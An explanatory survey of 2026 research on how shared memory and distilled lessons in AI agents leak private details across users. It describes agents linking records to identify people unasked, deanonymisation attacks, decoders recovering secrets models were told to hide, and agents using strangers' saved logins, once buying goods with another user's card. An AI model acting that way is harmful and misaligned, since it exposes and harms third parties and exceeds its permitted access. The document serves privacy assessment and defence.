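With invented rates of 50% for T, 3% for F and 2% for G, precision is 94% if every subject is among the candidates, but only 20% if one subject in a hundred is. An attacker can raise precision by naming someone only when very sure. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit accounts into an earlier and a later half, and calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could keep precision at 90% and still identify about 9% of the people who had one.

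### Identification that nobody asked for

A recipient might identify a source user without meaning to. Ko and colleagues tested this with pairs of invented tables of ten people each, one with identities and one without. Exactly one person appeared in both. They gave an agent an ordinary analytical question that required both tables, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more, and checked whether the agent linked that person's two records while answering.

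GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25% of cases, depending on the kind of clue the tables shared, and Claude 4.5 in 70 to 80%. When the user asked outright for a link, without naming anyone, the rates rose to 80 to 90% for GPT-5 and 85 to 100% for Claude 4.5. Each figure comes from only 20 pairs of tables, and picking one person out of ten is far easier than picking one out of a country. But a recipient's agent could also have few candidates to choose from. If it has just read a staff list for its user and then retrieves a lesson about an unnamed colleague, it needs to compare only a few dozen people.

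Telling Claude 4.5 not to link the tables cut its average on the harmless questions from 77% to 7%. It also made the model refuse legitimate work. On requests that named a target, the share of tasks it completed fell from 99% to 45%.

Ko and colleagues also tried to identify people from real records. They selected 40 search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests from a large set that AOL published in 2006, and an agent identified the people behind ten of them. They then selected 30 conversations with private content from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions in their own research group, masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave all 30 to the agent together. The agent correctly named one member of the group.

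Identifying that one person is the closest these studies come to identifying a source user, because the text came from ordinary use of an assistant. It doesn't give a rate, since the group had at most 12 possible users and nobody knew how many of them had written the 30 conversations. The agent also had whole conversations rather than lessons. Ko and colleagues say their case studies cannot establish how often this happens.

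### AgentDoxx, an attack with an answer key

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx to measure identification from interviews whose subjects' identities they already knew. They began with 822 people who had answered questions on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people say who they are, and had linked to pages about themselves. One model gathered facts from those pages. Another wrote a fictional interview with each person about using AI at work, with instructions to hint at direct identifiers rather than state them. The researchers removed every personal name and reviewed the transcripts that two other models had flagged.

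About 52% of the facts gathered were stated or implied in the invented interviews. When 30 people tried to tell a sample of these interviews from Anthropic's real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. The invented interviews therefore read like real ones, but that doesn't show that real people reveal as much about themselves.

Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning setting and web search setting. Those with search could make up to ten searches, and the researchers blocked results from r/IAmA. The five best combinations each identified between 47.0 and 48.3% of the 822 people. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a safeguard that a provider adds to its own service would not stop someone from using these models to identify people.

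With web search switched off, three open-weight models still identified between 15 and 28% of the people, using only what they had learned in training. People who have held a public question session are probably better represented in training data than most. For them at least, an operator can't rely on keeping the assistant offline to prevent identification.

For everyone else, the attack depends on what is on the web. When the right name appeared in a search result, the models identified the person 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration retrieved the name for only 53.3% of the interviews.

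The models' stated confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether a name was correct. The models often proposed several people for one interview, and for the six strongest configurations with search, only 18 to 45% of all the names were correct. Of the names given with high or very high confidence, 89 to 97% were correct. An attacker who didn't know the right answers could keep those names and discard the rest. This filter doesn't work for every model, because when Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence "high" rather than "very high", it was right only 44% of the time.

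Even at 97% precision, a model names the wrong person in three of every hundred confident claims. Wen and Li looked at cases where the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer. In 81.6% of those cases, it named another specific person.

The models' success depended heavily on the person's job. They identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, averaged over all configurations and counting only confident claims. Wen and Li say this is because a professor's university, subject and publications are all indexed and together point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast. Journalists, film-makers and company founders or chief executives make up over 40% of the 822 people. A veterinary nurse probably has a much smaller public record than any of them.

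### Why 3.4% and 48% do not conflict

The two rates measure different things. Wen and Li chose the 822 people because each had a page online with enough facts for an interview, and a model wrote the interview from those facts, so every interview had matching public material. Most of Anthropic's 1,250 participants came from the general workforce, and many may have no page online that mentions the projects or habits they described.

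This difference could account for the whole gap. If 7% of the real participants had a public record like those of the 822, and nobody could identify the other 93%, a method that identified 48% of the first group would identify 3.4% of all the participants. The 7% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real share.

The scoring also differed. An interview counted toward the 48% if any name the model offered was correct, however low the model's confidence. A match counted toward the 43 only if it held up across repeated runs. The search behind the 43 also relied mainly on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, while the 48% comes from the best of 15 configurations. Raising reasoning effort alone increased the share of the 822 that GPT-5 Mini identified from 24.8% at its lowest setting to 38.7% at a high one. A stronger model might well find more than 43 of the real participants.

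The 48% rate is the more relevant warning for an anecdote about a professor or the founder of a company. A rate nearer 3.4% is more plausible when the anecdote is about an ordinary user and the reader is a stranger who can only search the web. Neither rate predicts how often people would be identified from a shared store, and neither measures identification by colleagues and relatives, who can recognise a story without searching for it.

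### From an interview to two sentences

An interviewee in AgentDoxx speaks about 800 words, and a lesson may have 25. A lesson will often be much safer because it has room for fewer details. None of the four teams tested this by attacking an interview and then a short lesson drawn from it. Two of them varied how much the attacker knew, but with film ratings rather than stories.

Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack on groups of 1,000 subscribers. They gave an AI agent two, four, six or eight of a person's ratings, after changing half the scores by a star and shifting the dates by up to three weeks. GPT-5 identified 79.2% of the people from two ratings, 94.8% from four and 99.0% from eight. Claude 4.5 identified 53.3% from two and 97.3% from eight.

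Lermen and colleagues got much lower figures, at 90% precision, for 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in two sets of forums. They tried to match each user's posts in one set to the same user's posts in the other.

| Films the user mentioned in both sets | Users matched |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 48.1% |

More shared details made people easier to find in both experiments, but the rates for similar numbers of films differed widely. The Reddit pool was nearly ten times as large. A model also had to guess most of the Reddit ratings from people's writing, whereas Netflix had recorded exact scores and dates. The Reddit users who shared ten films may have differed from the others in further ways, such as writing more about each film. An assessor therefore can't apply a rate per detail from either study to lessons.

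The number of words is an even poorer guide. In AgentDoxx interviews, the first answer, in which people describe their work, makes up about 16% of the interviewee's words but contains 47.7% of the identifying facts. Distillation could pack such facts even more densely. For example, this 25-word lesson keeps every detail that narrowed 60 million people to one: "A male veterinary nurse on a small island reported missing ketamine and lost his job nine days later. His dated email won him a settlement."

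Cutting one or two details from that lesson would greatly increase the number of people it matches. Without the island, the first clause fits any of the country's 1,000 male veterinary nurses. If one in a hundred of them lost his job over missing drugs, the lesson matches ten people. Removing his sex as well raises that to about 200. These counts ignore the nine days and the settlement, which would narrow the search for anyone who knew about them.

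A two-sentence lesson about a dismissal also gives a stranger far less to check than the scientists' interviews did, and there may be no public page to check it against. Li accepted a match only when the methods, timing, results and make-up of the team all agreed with a publication. Strangers would probably identify fewer people from short lessons than from the interviews, and a larger share of their guesses would be wrong.

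Several short lessons from one person can together identify that person. The agent that named a member of Ko and colleagues' research group combined clues from different conversations, none of which was enough alone. An observer can do the same if a shared store labels each lesson with its contributor, or if the lessons are similar enough for a reader to connect them. In either case, an assessor should test everything from one source user as a single text.

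## How much private detail survives when a conversation is turned into a lesson

Distilling a conversation into a lesson can remove private details as well as concentrate them. The 25-word lesson about Daniel kept everything that pointed to him, but a model with different instructions might have kept none of it. In 2026, two teams measured how much private detail survives in lessons meant for other users. Both searched the lessons for facts from the original sessions, and both used benchmark tasks, so the facts were not about real people. The teams reported rates of exposure and did not try to identify anyone.

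### The FederatedSkill audit

*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each user's agent distils its own sessions locally. The session record stays with the user, and the agent uploads only a patch listing files to add to, change in or delete from a library of written skills. A central agent reads everyone's patches and sends each user's library an update adapted to that user's model and software. As in ShareMem, the distillation prompt tells the model to leave out values, ID numbers and results that belong to a single task.

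The lessons stayed useful under that instruction. With three users whose agents all ran the same model, sharing lessons raised the average success rate on 20 kinds of workplace task from 37.4% to 45.8%. The researchers audited 54 units from this run, one for each combination of six kinds of task, three users and three rounds. Each unit had its own session record and outgoing lesson.

A language model read every record in full, listed specific items such as names, file paths and figures, and labelled each one as sensitive, necessary for the task or neutral. The audit counts only the 1,123 sensitive items, so it excludes words like "inventory" that any lesson on the subject would need.

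An item counts as leaked into a text if the text contains it word for word, or if two language models from different providers both classify the text as revealing it. The leak rate is the number of leaked items divided by 1,123. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Text searched | Sensitive items found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw session record | 1,123 | 100% | |
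| Ordinary summary by a language model | 584 | 52.0% | 49.1 to 54.9% |
| Public description of the task | 253 | 22.53% | 20.2 to 25.1% |
| Outgoing lesson | 57 | 5.08% | 3.9 to 6.5% |
| Accumulated library after the last round | 35 | 3.12% | 2.3 to 4.3% |
| Merged update sent back to users | 1 | 0.09% | 0.02 to 0.5% |
| Lesson from an unrelated kind of task | 1 | 0.09% | 0.02 to 0.5% |

Ordinary summaries protect private details poorly. A model asked for a summary, with no instruction to generalise, kept more than half of the sensitive items. Asking for a reusable lesson instead cut that rate by a factor of ten. Bank account numbers, prices, dates and filenames survived in the summaries 80 to 100% of the time, but never in the lessons. The details that did survive in the lessons were mostly closely tied to the task, such as unexplained constants in a calculation, 12.1% of which survived.

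The 5.08% is the share of sensitive items that survived, so it does not mean that 5% of lessons leak. The average session contained about 21 sensitive items, and the 57 that survived across all sessions come to roughly one per outgoing lesson. If every item had an independent 5.08% chance of surviving, about two thirds of the lessons would contain at least one. The share would be lower if the leaks were concentrated in a few lessons.

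The unrelated lessons are a control for how often the method finds an item by coincidence, which was once in 1,123. The merged updates scored the same, so on this test the text the central agent sends out contains no more private detail from the session than an unrelated lesson does.

### Why a public description scores higher than a lesson

The public description reveals four times as many sensitive items as a lesson distilled from the session itself, even though the researchers derived the description from the name of the task and it contains nothing private. The labelling model probably labelled many items sensitive that anyone who knew the task could have stated or guessed. A lesson can score lower because the researchers prompt the model to leave out the particulars of the task, while a description is meant to supply them.

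This makes the 5.08% harder to interpret, because the leak rate for real secrets could be anywhere from zero to 6.6%. It is zero if all 57 surviving items were among the 253 that the description reveals, and 6.6% (57 of the other 870 items) if none were.

The library scores higher than the merged update because an update contains only one round's changes, while a detail that enters the library in any round stays there until it is removed. In one case, a user's agent wrote a formula that referred to "week 4", which was correct only for the task it had just done. The agent changed this to "first period" two rounds later, when the same user had a different version of the task.

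In another case, the library built up a table of field names from four earlier tasks, on subjects such as closed departments and retired schools. An agent that later had to compare two lists of data-centre hardware followed the table and failed, while another user's agent, which had never received the table, passed. Details from old tasks can persist even when they make the library worse.

Accumulation may not explain the whole difference. Nine updates at 0.09% each would add up to only 0.8%, although nine at the top of the interval would reach 4.5%. Each user also has a separate library in this design, so some of the 35 items may be details stored in the library of the user they came from, which is not cross-user leakage. If all users shared one library, the accumulated figure would be the one to monitor.

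### Rebuilding the task and planting canaries

Yang and colleagues tested whether a lesson gives away what the session was about, which a list of items can't show. They gave a language model only the outgoing lesson and asked it to reconstruct the original task description. They scored the reconstructions by cosine similarity, which compares the embeddings of two texts and is closer to 1 when their meanings are more alike. Reconstructions from the lessons scored 0.532, compared with 0.357 from lessons about unrelated tasks and 0.799 from ordinary summaries.

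The researchers conclude that a lesson reveals little more about the task than an unrelated one does. This understates the difference, since 0.532 is about 40% of the way from the figure for unrelated lessons to the figure for summaries. Some disclosure is unavoidable because a lesson has to indicate what it is for. But the subject of a conversation can itself be private. A lesson on "how to contest a dismissal after reporting missing drugs" reveals a good deal even if it contains no sensitive items.

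Because the benchmark has no real personal data, the researchers also planted six canaries: two full names, an employee number, a number formatted like a US social security number, an internal email address and a confidential project code. They inserted each into the user's request, the agent's reasoning and a tool result in nine sessions, then had a model distil the sessions again. None of the 54 checks found a canary in a lesson.

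All nine sessions involved the same kind of task, modelling pay scenarios, and 54 results without a leak can't rule out a leak rate of a few per cent. The canaries were also easy to drop, because an employee number adds nothing to a method for modelling pay. Daniel's details would be harder to drop, because the missing ketamine, the email that night and the dismissal nine days later identify him and are also what make his experience worth passing on.

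Yang and colleagues warn that organisations may put too much trust in results like these, which are measurements without a formal guarantee such as differential privacy.

### Separate writers and four audiences

FederatedSkill depends on the distilling model to leave private details out. MixUA, a system that Wang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services described in November 2026, also restricts who can read each lesson by assigning it to one of four audiences. An agent here means a particular language model with particular software around it, and many users can use the same agent.

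| Audience | Who can read the lesson | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | The same user with the same agent | A wish for short replies from an agent that tends to ramble |
| User | The same user with any agent | A preferred document format |
| Agent | Any user with the same agent | A quirk in how that agent calls a tool |
| Global | Everyone | A defect in a software library |

Wang and colleagues state the rule for choosing an audience as

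Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e).

Aud(e) is the set of user–agent pairs that may read lesson e. G(e) is the set of pairs for which the lesson is valid, and D(e) is the set it can reach without exposing the user it came from. The rule to keep a dated copy of a report, on its own, is valid and safe for everyone. Daniel's story with the names removed might help just as many people, but D(e) would include only Daniel, so the story could not be shared with anyone else without exposing him.

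In practice, a language model has to judge which details belong to D(e). It splits each session record into a reusable stream, which holds the technical lesson, and a protected stream, which holds facts specific to the user. The model is prompted to generalise identifying details in the reusable stream, for example by replacing a file path that contains someone's name with a placeholder. ID numbers and passwords should go into neither stream.

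Two isolated writers then turn the streams into lessons. The software labels each lesson by the stream it came from, and a protected lesson can go only to the pair or user audience, regardless of the writer's choice. An optional review after each round moves lessons between audiences and merges duplicates, but it can't make a protected lesson available to other users. These protections depend on the first model splitting the material correctly. If it puts a private detail in the reusable stream, the resulting lesson won't be labeled as protected, so the software won't stop the detail from reaching everyone.

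### Private facts in a messy workspace

To test MixUA, the team built a benchmark called CrossLearnBench from seven existing task sets, mainly programming and spreadsheet work. Five invented users worked with seven agents over three rounds of 171 attempts each. Every user had nine identifying details, such as a name, address and social security number, which always counted as private. Each user also had 14 other facts, on subjects such as health, religion and past relationships.

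People differ about what they consider private, so the researchers matched each invented user to a real respondent in a 2014 Pew Research Center survey. One user considered one of the 14 facts private, and another considered 12 private.

Before each attempt, the researchers hid some of these facts in the folder where the agent would work. A half-completed form, such as a loan application, held all nine identifying details. Up to three more files with ordinary names held three of the other facts among harmless notes. The agent received no hint that the files mattered. The researchers avoided obvious placeholders, such as phone numbers beginning with 555, because a capable agent would take them as a sign that it was being tested.

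The researchers then checked the memory for each planted fact. Private facts were forbidden anywhere another user could read them, and ID numbers were forbidden anywhere in memory. The researchers tested two kinds of writer, one that returned all its lessons in a single response and one that worked as an agent and could inspect the memory before editing it.

| Version of MixUA | Attempts in which the agent opened a planted file | Planted facts in a forbidden place | Probes that found a user's preference in another user's memory |
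|---|---|---|---|
| Single-response writer | 26% | 0 | 4.8% |
| Single-response writer with review | 24% | 0 | 3.6% |
| Agentic writer | 11% | 4 | 1.3% |
| Agentic writer with review | 12% | 0 | 0.9% |

Each version received about 18,000 probes, so the worst result was four in 18,000, or 0.02%. The four versions still raised success rates by 13 to 16 percentage points over agents with no memory, compared with 11.5 points for a single global store.

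The 0.02% leak rate would be higher if it counted only facts that an agent had seen. The agentic writer's agents opened a planted file in 11% of attempts, and a fact in an unopened file can't leak. If the probes were spread evenly across attempts, about 2,000 of the 18,000 were about facts that an agent could have passed on, and the four leaks would be 0.2% of those.

The search could also have missed leaks. The researchers checked every probe for the exact planted text, but had a language model look for paraphrases in only a fifth of them. A lesson that reported someone's diagnosis in different words would usually have gone undetected.

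In one case, the split worked as intended. While solving a programming puzzle, an agent read a planted worksheet for renewing a passport, which put the holder's name, age, address and date of birth in the session record. The splitting model sent the algorithm to the reusable stream and a note about the worksheet, without any of its values, to the protected stream. Two lessons about the puzzle reached other users, without any of the planted facts. As with the canaries in FederatedSkill, the private material was unrelated to the task.

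Preferences were more closely tied to the work and leaked far more often. They covered the filename, date format, sections and punctuation each user wanted in a summary document, so finding one in another user's memory would hardly identify anyone. But Daniel's occupation could pass from a conversation into a shared lesson in the same way if it looked like part of how to do the job.

A smaller test suggests that a boundary enforced by software is safer than one that a model has to judge. Users asked one agent to keep a work codename, a server name and a ticket prefix to itself. The model writing the memory had to limit these details to that user and agent (the pair audience) rather than share them with all the user's agents (the user audience), and no label forced that choice. The memory contained at least one of the details in 22% of the user's personal tasks with other agents, compared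 with 95% when there was no pair audience. These leaks were between one user's own agents, so no other person saw the details.

The researchers also ran the system with more users, assigning tasks at random. They found two planted facts in 9,753 probes with five users, three in 57,913 with 20 users and none in 268,215 with 100 users. They tested each number of users only once, but the results show no sign that leakage of planted facts grows as users are added.

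Wang and colleagues warn that low leakage in their probes doesn't justify deploying shared memory without access control and a privacy review. Their invented users were also independent of one another, whereas real users belong to teams and families that share secrets. MixUA has no audience for such groups, only for a single user or all users.

### Writing style and personality

Both audits looked for facts, but a lesson can also preserve how someone writes and thinks. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Agents Learn to Be You* using persona skills, instructions that let an agent act for a particular person or in that person's manner.

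Researchers invented 50 users, each with a detailed profile, and simulated 50 conversations per user about everyday help, calculations and designing tools. Three language models then distilled the conversations into skills using three methods. A language model judged whether the skill reflected each property in the user's profile. The figures for GPT 5.4 are typical.

| Part of the profile | Share reflected in the skill, by method |
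|---|---|
| Name, age, gender, race and birthplace | 2.4 to 19.2% |
| Education, occupation and experience | 20.5 to 62.5% |
| Personality | 69.0 to 75.7% |
| Communication style | 88.0 to 92.0% |

These skills contained few direct identifiers for a filter to remove, but they kept most of the person's personality and nearly all of their style. An agent using such a skill could also reproduce the style. With one of the three methods, the agent used the person's characteristic expressions often enough to close 88% of the gap between a generic agent and one with the full profile.

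One of the skills describes an invented film critic. The distilling model left out the critic's employer and current city because the conversations did not establish them. It kept the speciality in made-for-television films, the teaching work, the critic's age group, a probable attachment to the Pacific Northwest and a habit of opening sentences with "What's interesting is". Each is a quasi-identifier, and together they might be enough for a reader who follows television criticism to think of a particular person, though Xiang and colleagues didn't test this.

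These rates are probably much higher than a shared store of procedures would show, because a persona skill is meant to preserve a person's manner and the simulated users were told to show their traits in what they asked. The scores also have no control like the unrelated lessons in FederatedSkill. A judge might well find "conscientious" reflected in a stranger's skill, so part of the personality score may come from traits that many people share.

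The researchers rewrote every message in a neutral form before the assistant saw it, but this helped only partly. The share of communication style in GPT 5.4's skills fell to between 67 and 72%, while the share of personality fell by at most six points. A model can infer that someone is exacting from what they ask for, even when the wording is neutral.

For most shared lessons, the practical danger is a phrase copied from the source user. If the phrase also appears in public, a stranger could search for it, as Ayers and colleagues did with quoted tweets. Someone who knows the user might recognise the phrase without searching.

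### Topic and structure

A text's meaning can also survive after its exact wording is lost. In *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), agents shared step-by-step accounts of how they solved problems, but not the problems themselves. A server condensed these accounts into a library of general insights. To test what the accounts revealed, the researchers attacked them with a method designed to recover the text a model had received.

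Each recovered text was compared with the original using the token F1 score, which is 1 if the two consist of exactly the same words and 0 if they share none. All the scores were below 0.25, and the attack recovered no personally identifiable information. The accounts also shared almost no four-word sequences with the original questions.

Low word overlap is weak evidence of privacy. For example, one sentence might read "A male veterinary nurse on a small island reported missing ketamine and lost his job" and another "The man who nursed animals on Norray was sacked after flagging a shortage of anaesthetic". They share only the words "a" and "on", so their word-overlap F1 score is 0.13 and they have no four-word sequence in common. But the second tells the same story and identifies the nurse more precisely, because it names the island.

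The reconstruction test in FederatedSkill compares meanings, so it would be better at catching this. But a similarity score covers the whole text equally, while identification may depend on one clause. Yao and colleagues used benchmark problems, which reveal little about anyone's life. They note that they didn't study broader privacy risks and offer no formal guarantee.

### What ChatGPT keeps about its users

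All of these experiments used invented people or benchmark tasks. The best evidence about real conversations comes from ChatGPT's memories, the short notes it keeps to personalise later chats with the same user. They show what a deployed assistant keeps when people talk about their own lives, although they aren't shared lessons and there is good reason to store personal details in them.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The histories contained 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80. Only 4% of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something, and ChatGPT saved the other 96% without one.

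GPT-4o classified 28% of the memories as containing personal data, as the law defines it, and 7% as containing data from the categories that the law protects most strictly, most often health. Both figures are approximate, because the model agreed with human annotators only 73% of the time on a sample of 100 memories, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

The model also found psychological information in 52% of the memories, and it agreed with the annotators on this category 93% of the time. Most of this information concerned what the user wanted, but some was more personal, such as one user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. Once the user's name was removed, a search for names, numbers and places would find nothing in such a memory.

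Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had provided. The remaining 16% matter for testing because a memory can contain a conclusion the user never stated. An assessor who lists the facts in a conversation and searches the lessons for them would miss a private inference first made during distillation. Such an inference could also be wrong and still be linked to the right person.

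The assistant saved a memory after only about one in eleven of the messages in these conversations. The researchers trained other models to imitate its choices and concluded that saving something from every message would have exposed more sensitive information. An operator can therefore reduce exposure by distilling fewer conversations and by distilling each one more carefully.

*What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, by Garimella, is a larger but rougher analysis of 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. About 65% of the memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. Others were very specific. One listed six medicines, most with doses, and another contained the username and password for a student's database.

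In that sample, 5.8% of the memories contained identifying information about someone other than the user, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. More than a quarter of the users had at least one such memory. Ruth Kerr is also a third party in Daniel's story, and a system that protects only the source user's details would leave hers in place.

Garimella also had a language model rate how easily someone could identify each of the 577 users with three or more memories from their combined memories. It rated 83% as medium risk and 2.3% (13 people) as high risk. The analysis took a few hours, and Garimella describes it as a first pass. The ratings reflect combinations of details such as a name, employer and city, many of which a shared store would be expected to remove. Nobody searched for any of the users, so the 83% is a model's judgment and can't be used as an identification rate.

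## How stored details reach another user

A private detail that survives distillation can do harm only once the application retrieves it for another user. A similarity search can return anyone's note unless the system checks who may read it. Some systems lack this check, and in others a wrong label or a coding error makes it fail. Even when the check works, an answer can reveal a detail without stating it.

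### Searching everyone's notes at once

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study called MemLeak, which traced leaks between simulated users to a single search over all their notes. Suppose Daniel had asked his assistant to remember that he was appealing against his dismissal, and a colleague at Norray Vets later asked about her own notice period. A search over everyone's notes could add Daniel's note to the model's context as if it were hers. She might then get advice about an appeal she had never made, and guess that it was Daniel's.

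In the MemLeak experiments, any one of three measures could block this path. The operator could keep a separate store for each user, filter the search by owner, or check who owned each note before the model read it. Lin and colleagues state the general requirement as

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}.

When a person makes a request, a search of the assistant's memory returns a set of notes. Each returned note must have that person in its scope, which is the set of people allowed to read it.

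This rule protects private notes much better than shared lessons, because a lesson scoped to every user passes the check whatever it contains. Lin and colleagues call for a separate check of all the entries that went into a summary before a system releases it.

People can also extract other users' records on purpose. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) demonstrated this on agents that stored all users' records together.

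### A label lost during distillation

An ownership check depends on correct labels. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) reports a labelling fault in Engram, Deng's own open-source memory system. In the example, Alice wrote that she was meeting Mallory at 3pm at the Whitebridge, and Engram stored this as a note that only she could read. A language model later distilled the note into the fact "Alice meets Mallory at the Whitebridge". The distillation step had no user attached, so it left the new fact's owner blank. Engram treated notes with a blank owner as system notes, which everyone could read. When another user, Bob, searched for "Mallory", he got Alice's meeting.

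The permission check ran correctly and gave Bob access. Deng fixed the fault before it exposed any outside users, by adding one line of code that copies the owner from the original note. An operator could guard against similar mistakes by making unlabelled notes private by default.

Deng also found faults that leaked information between users without showing anyone another user's text. When a user saved a note, Engram discarded it if a very similar one already existed, even if it belonged to someone else. If Ruth Kerr saved a note about missing ketamine and then couldn't find it, she could infer that someone had already stored nearly the same thing. Another fault let the words in one user's notes change the order of another user's search results.

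Deng closed both channels. The signals are faint, but someone who already suspected Daniel might treat them as confirmation. An assessor who only searched answers for leaked text would miss the signals.

### Rules that the service did not apply

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested their own live memory service, MemClaw, in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. MemClaw lets a customer restrict a note to one agent or one team of agents. They set up four teams of six agents inside a single customer's account. One agent in each team stored two notes, one for the team and one for itself. All 24 agents then searched for all eight notes.

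The rules forbade 164 of these 192 searches from returning the note, but 72 of the 164 (44%) returned it anyway. The search also failed to find the note in four of the 28 cases where the agent was allowed to see it.

Another fault affected lookups by note ID. The service identified the agent making the request but checked only which customer it belonged to, so an agent with no permission to read other teams' notes could fetch one. The operator fixed this the next day, and 36 further forbidden lookups all failed. The separation between customers held throughout, so these leaks stayed within one organisation. That could still be serious for someone like Daniel, who would especially not want his employer to read his notes.

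The 44% is probably higher than ordinary use would produce, because each search used the text of its target note. But an assessor could easily miss the fault. In another test in the same study, agents from other teams made 80 searches for a different set of notes and found none, which on its own would have suggested a leak rate of no more than about 5%.

### Leakage without quotation

An answer can depend on a private note without repeating any of it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then sent harmless, unrelated requests and trained a separate decoder to work out the number from the answers. With the best combination of prompt and decoder, they recovered every two-digit secret in the test from two of the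 models, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6.

Fairoze and colleagues attribute this largely to suppression, in which a model systematically avoids the value it has to protect. For example, if a model produces hundreds of two-digit numbers but never 47, that suggests 47 is the secret. Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked more.

A second experiment more closely resembled an assistant's use of memory. Claude Opus 4.6 did routine tasks for invented people with detailed memories. A trained classifier then tried to infer 15 facts from Claude's answers, such as whether a person had a health condition. The researchers compared the classifier with a language model that judged only whether the text disclosed the fact.

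| Method | Facts detected when true | False alarms when not true |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the text | 8.2% | 2.4% |
| Trained classifier | 63.8% | About 32% |
| Trained classifier, stricter setting | 14.0% | 2.4% |

The 32% is calculated from the other published figures. If one user in ten had the condition, a positive result from the classifier would be right about 18% of the time, or 39% at the stricter setting. Both are better than the 10% expected from guessing, but most positive results would still be wrong.

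The attack also has demanding requirements. The attacker must be able to query the same model, know what kind of information its context contains and choose in advance which fact to look for. To recover the secret numbers, the attacker also had to know how many digits they had, and the operator had to have told the model to protect that specific number. The decoder could not recover the number when the operator gave only a general instruction to be discreet.

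A recipient who asks one question is therefore unlikely to learn anything this way. A determined observer might detect that the model had read a lesson about missing drugs, but would not discover the eleven vials unless they already thought to look for them. The experiment also used one person's memories, but detecting a lesson shared between users would not show whom it described. The main consequence for assessors is that searching answers for private facts can miss some leakage. An operator can rule out this route only by keeping the detail out of the model's context.

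### Misapplied lessons

A lesson learned from one user can also lead an assistant to give another user wrong answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this contamination in *No Attacker Needed*. In one of their examples, a user tells a hospital-data agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this, and a later user who means the calendar year gets a count of two patients instead of none.

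The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it, and paired them with other users' tasks. The convention changed the result in 59.6% and 70.7% of runs on two hospital databases, and in 57.4% on a simulated Slack workspace. These rates are high partly because the researchers wrote each convention to cause an error if the agent reused it, and kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention.

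None of these figures measures identification, since a wrong patient count doesn't show whose convention caused it. Errors and identification can occur separately. If an assistant applied Daniel's experience to a recipient in a country with different employment law, she might get bad advice and learn nothing about him, but she might also recognise him from advice that suited her perfectly.

The researchers had a language model remove local conventions from each interaction before storing it. Contamination fell to 6% on Slack, where the agent reused conversations, but only to 33% and 41% on the databases. The stored database solutions included program code, and the conventions remained in that code after the model had cleaned the text around it. An identifying file name or comment could remain in a written skill in the same way.

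### Another person's login

If a shared store contains a password, an agent may use it to act in the source user's account, even if the recipient never learns whose account it is. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in *Whose Credential Is It?*, using a simulated set of apps with 99 invented users. They put 763 past logins into one store and retrieved five notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, those notes included another user's login.

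Agents hardly ever used these logins. DeepSeek's model used them in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in none of 30 runs with the second kind of note. A test that counted only exposure would have greatly overstated the problem.

The result changed when the researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with someone else's and worded it as the user's own record. Seven models then used the stranger's login in 80 to 94% of runs, and changed something in the stranger's account in up to 43%. One agent bought earbuds with the stranger's saved card and passed all nine of the task's automatic checks. On the email app, most misuse was reading the other person's mail, which is also a serious privacy breach.

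When the sentence that gave the login also named its owner, misuse fell from 92 of 305 matched runs to one. The position of the name mattered. With an owner tag at the end of the line, Claude Sonnet 5 still used the stranger's login in 28 of 35 runs, compared with 31 without a tag. When the label wrongly named the current user as the owner, much of the misuse returned.

This remedy would be a poor choice for shared lessons because it puts the source user's name into the recipient's context. Only separate stores for each user eliminated exposure in tests by So and colleagues, who recommend the remedy as an addition to such stores.

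### Incidents with real users

Washenko (2026) reports in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* that in October 2026 Meta suspended a feature for sharing conversations with its agent Muse after researchers accessed 6,800 of them, some containing internal company documents. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* that finding the conversations took no hacking expertise.

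TWiT.tv's *How Meta Muse's AI Assistant Exposed Sensitive Data* (2026) traces the leak to links users created with the "share" button. Muse put each conversation's title in the part of the web address that a browser looks up in the internet's domain name system. Some services keep searchable records of those lookups, so anyone could list the links and open them. The leak exposed real conversations, but Muse did not reuse a lesson from one user to answer another.

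A second set of complaints about Muse, from Meta's own employees, is harder to interpret because the details Muse gave them could have come from another person's account, or the model may have invented them. *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026) is a Ukrainian-language summary of a Reuters investigation of the employees' internal posts. Employees wrote that Muse had mentioned childcare requests they had never sent and bank balances that weren't theirs. One message about the weather and tides ended with balances of $2,722.58 and $5,899.57. Meta replied that employees often test versions of Muse that the public doesn't have.

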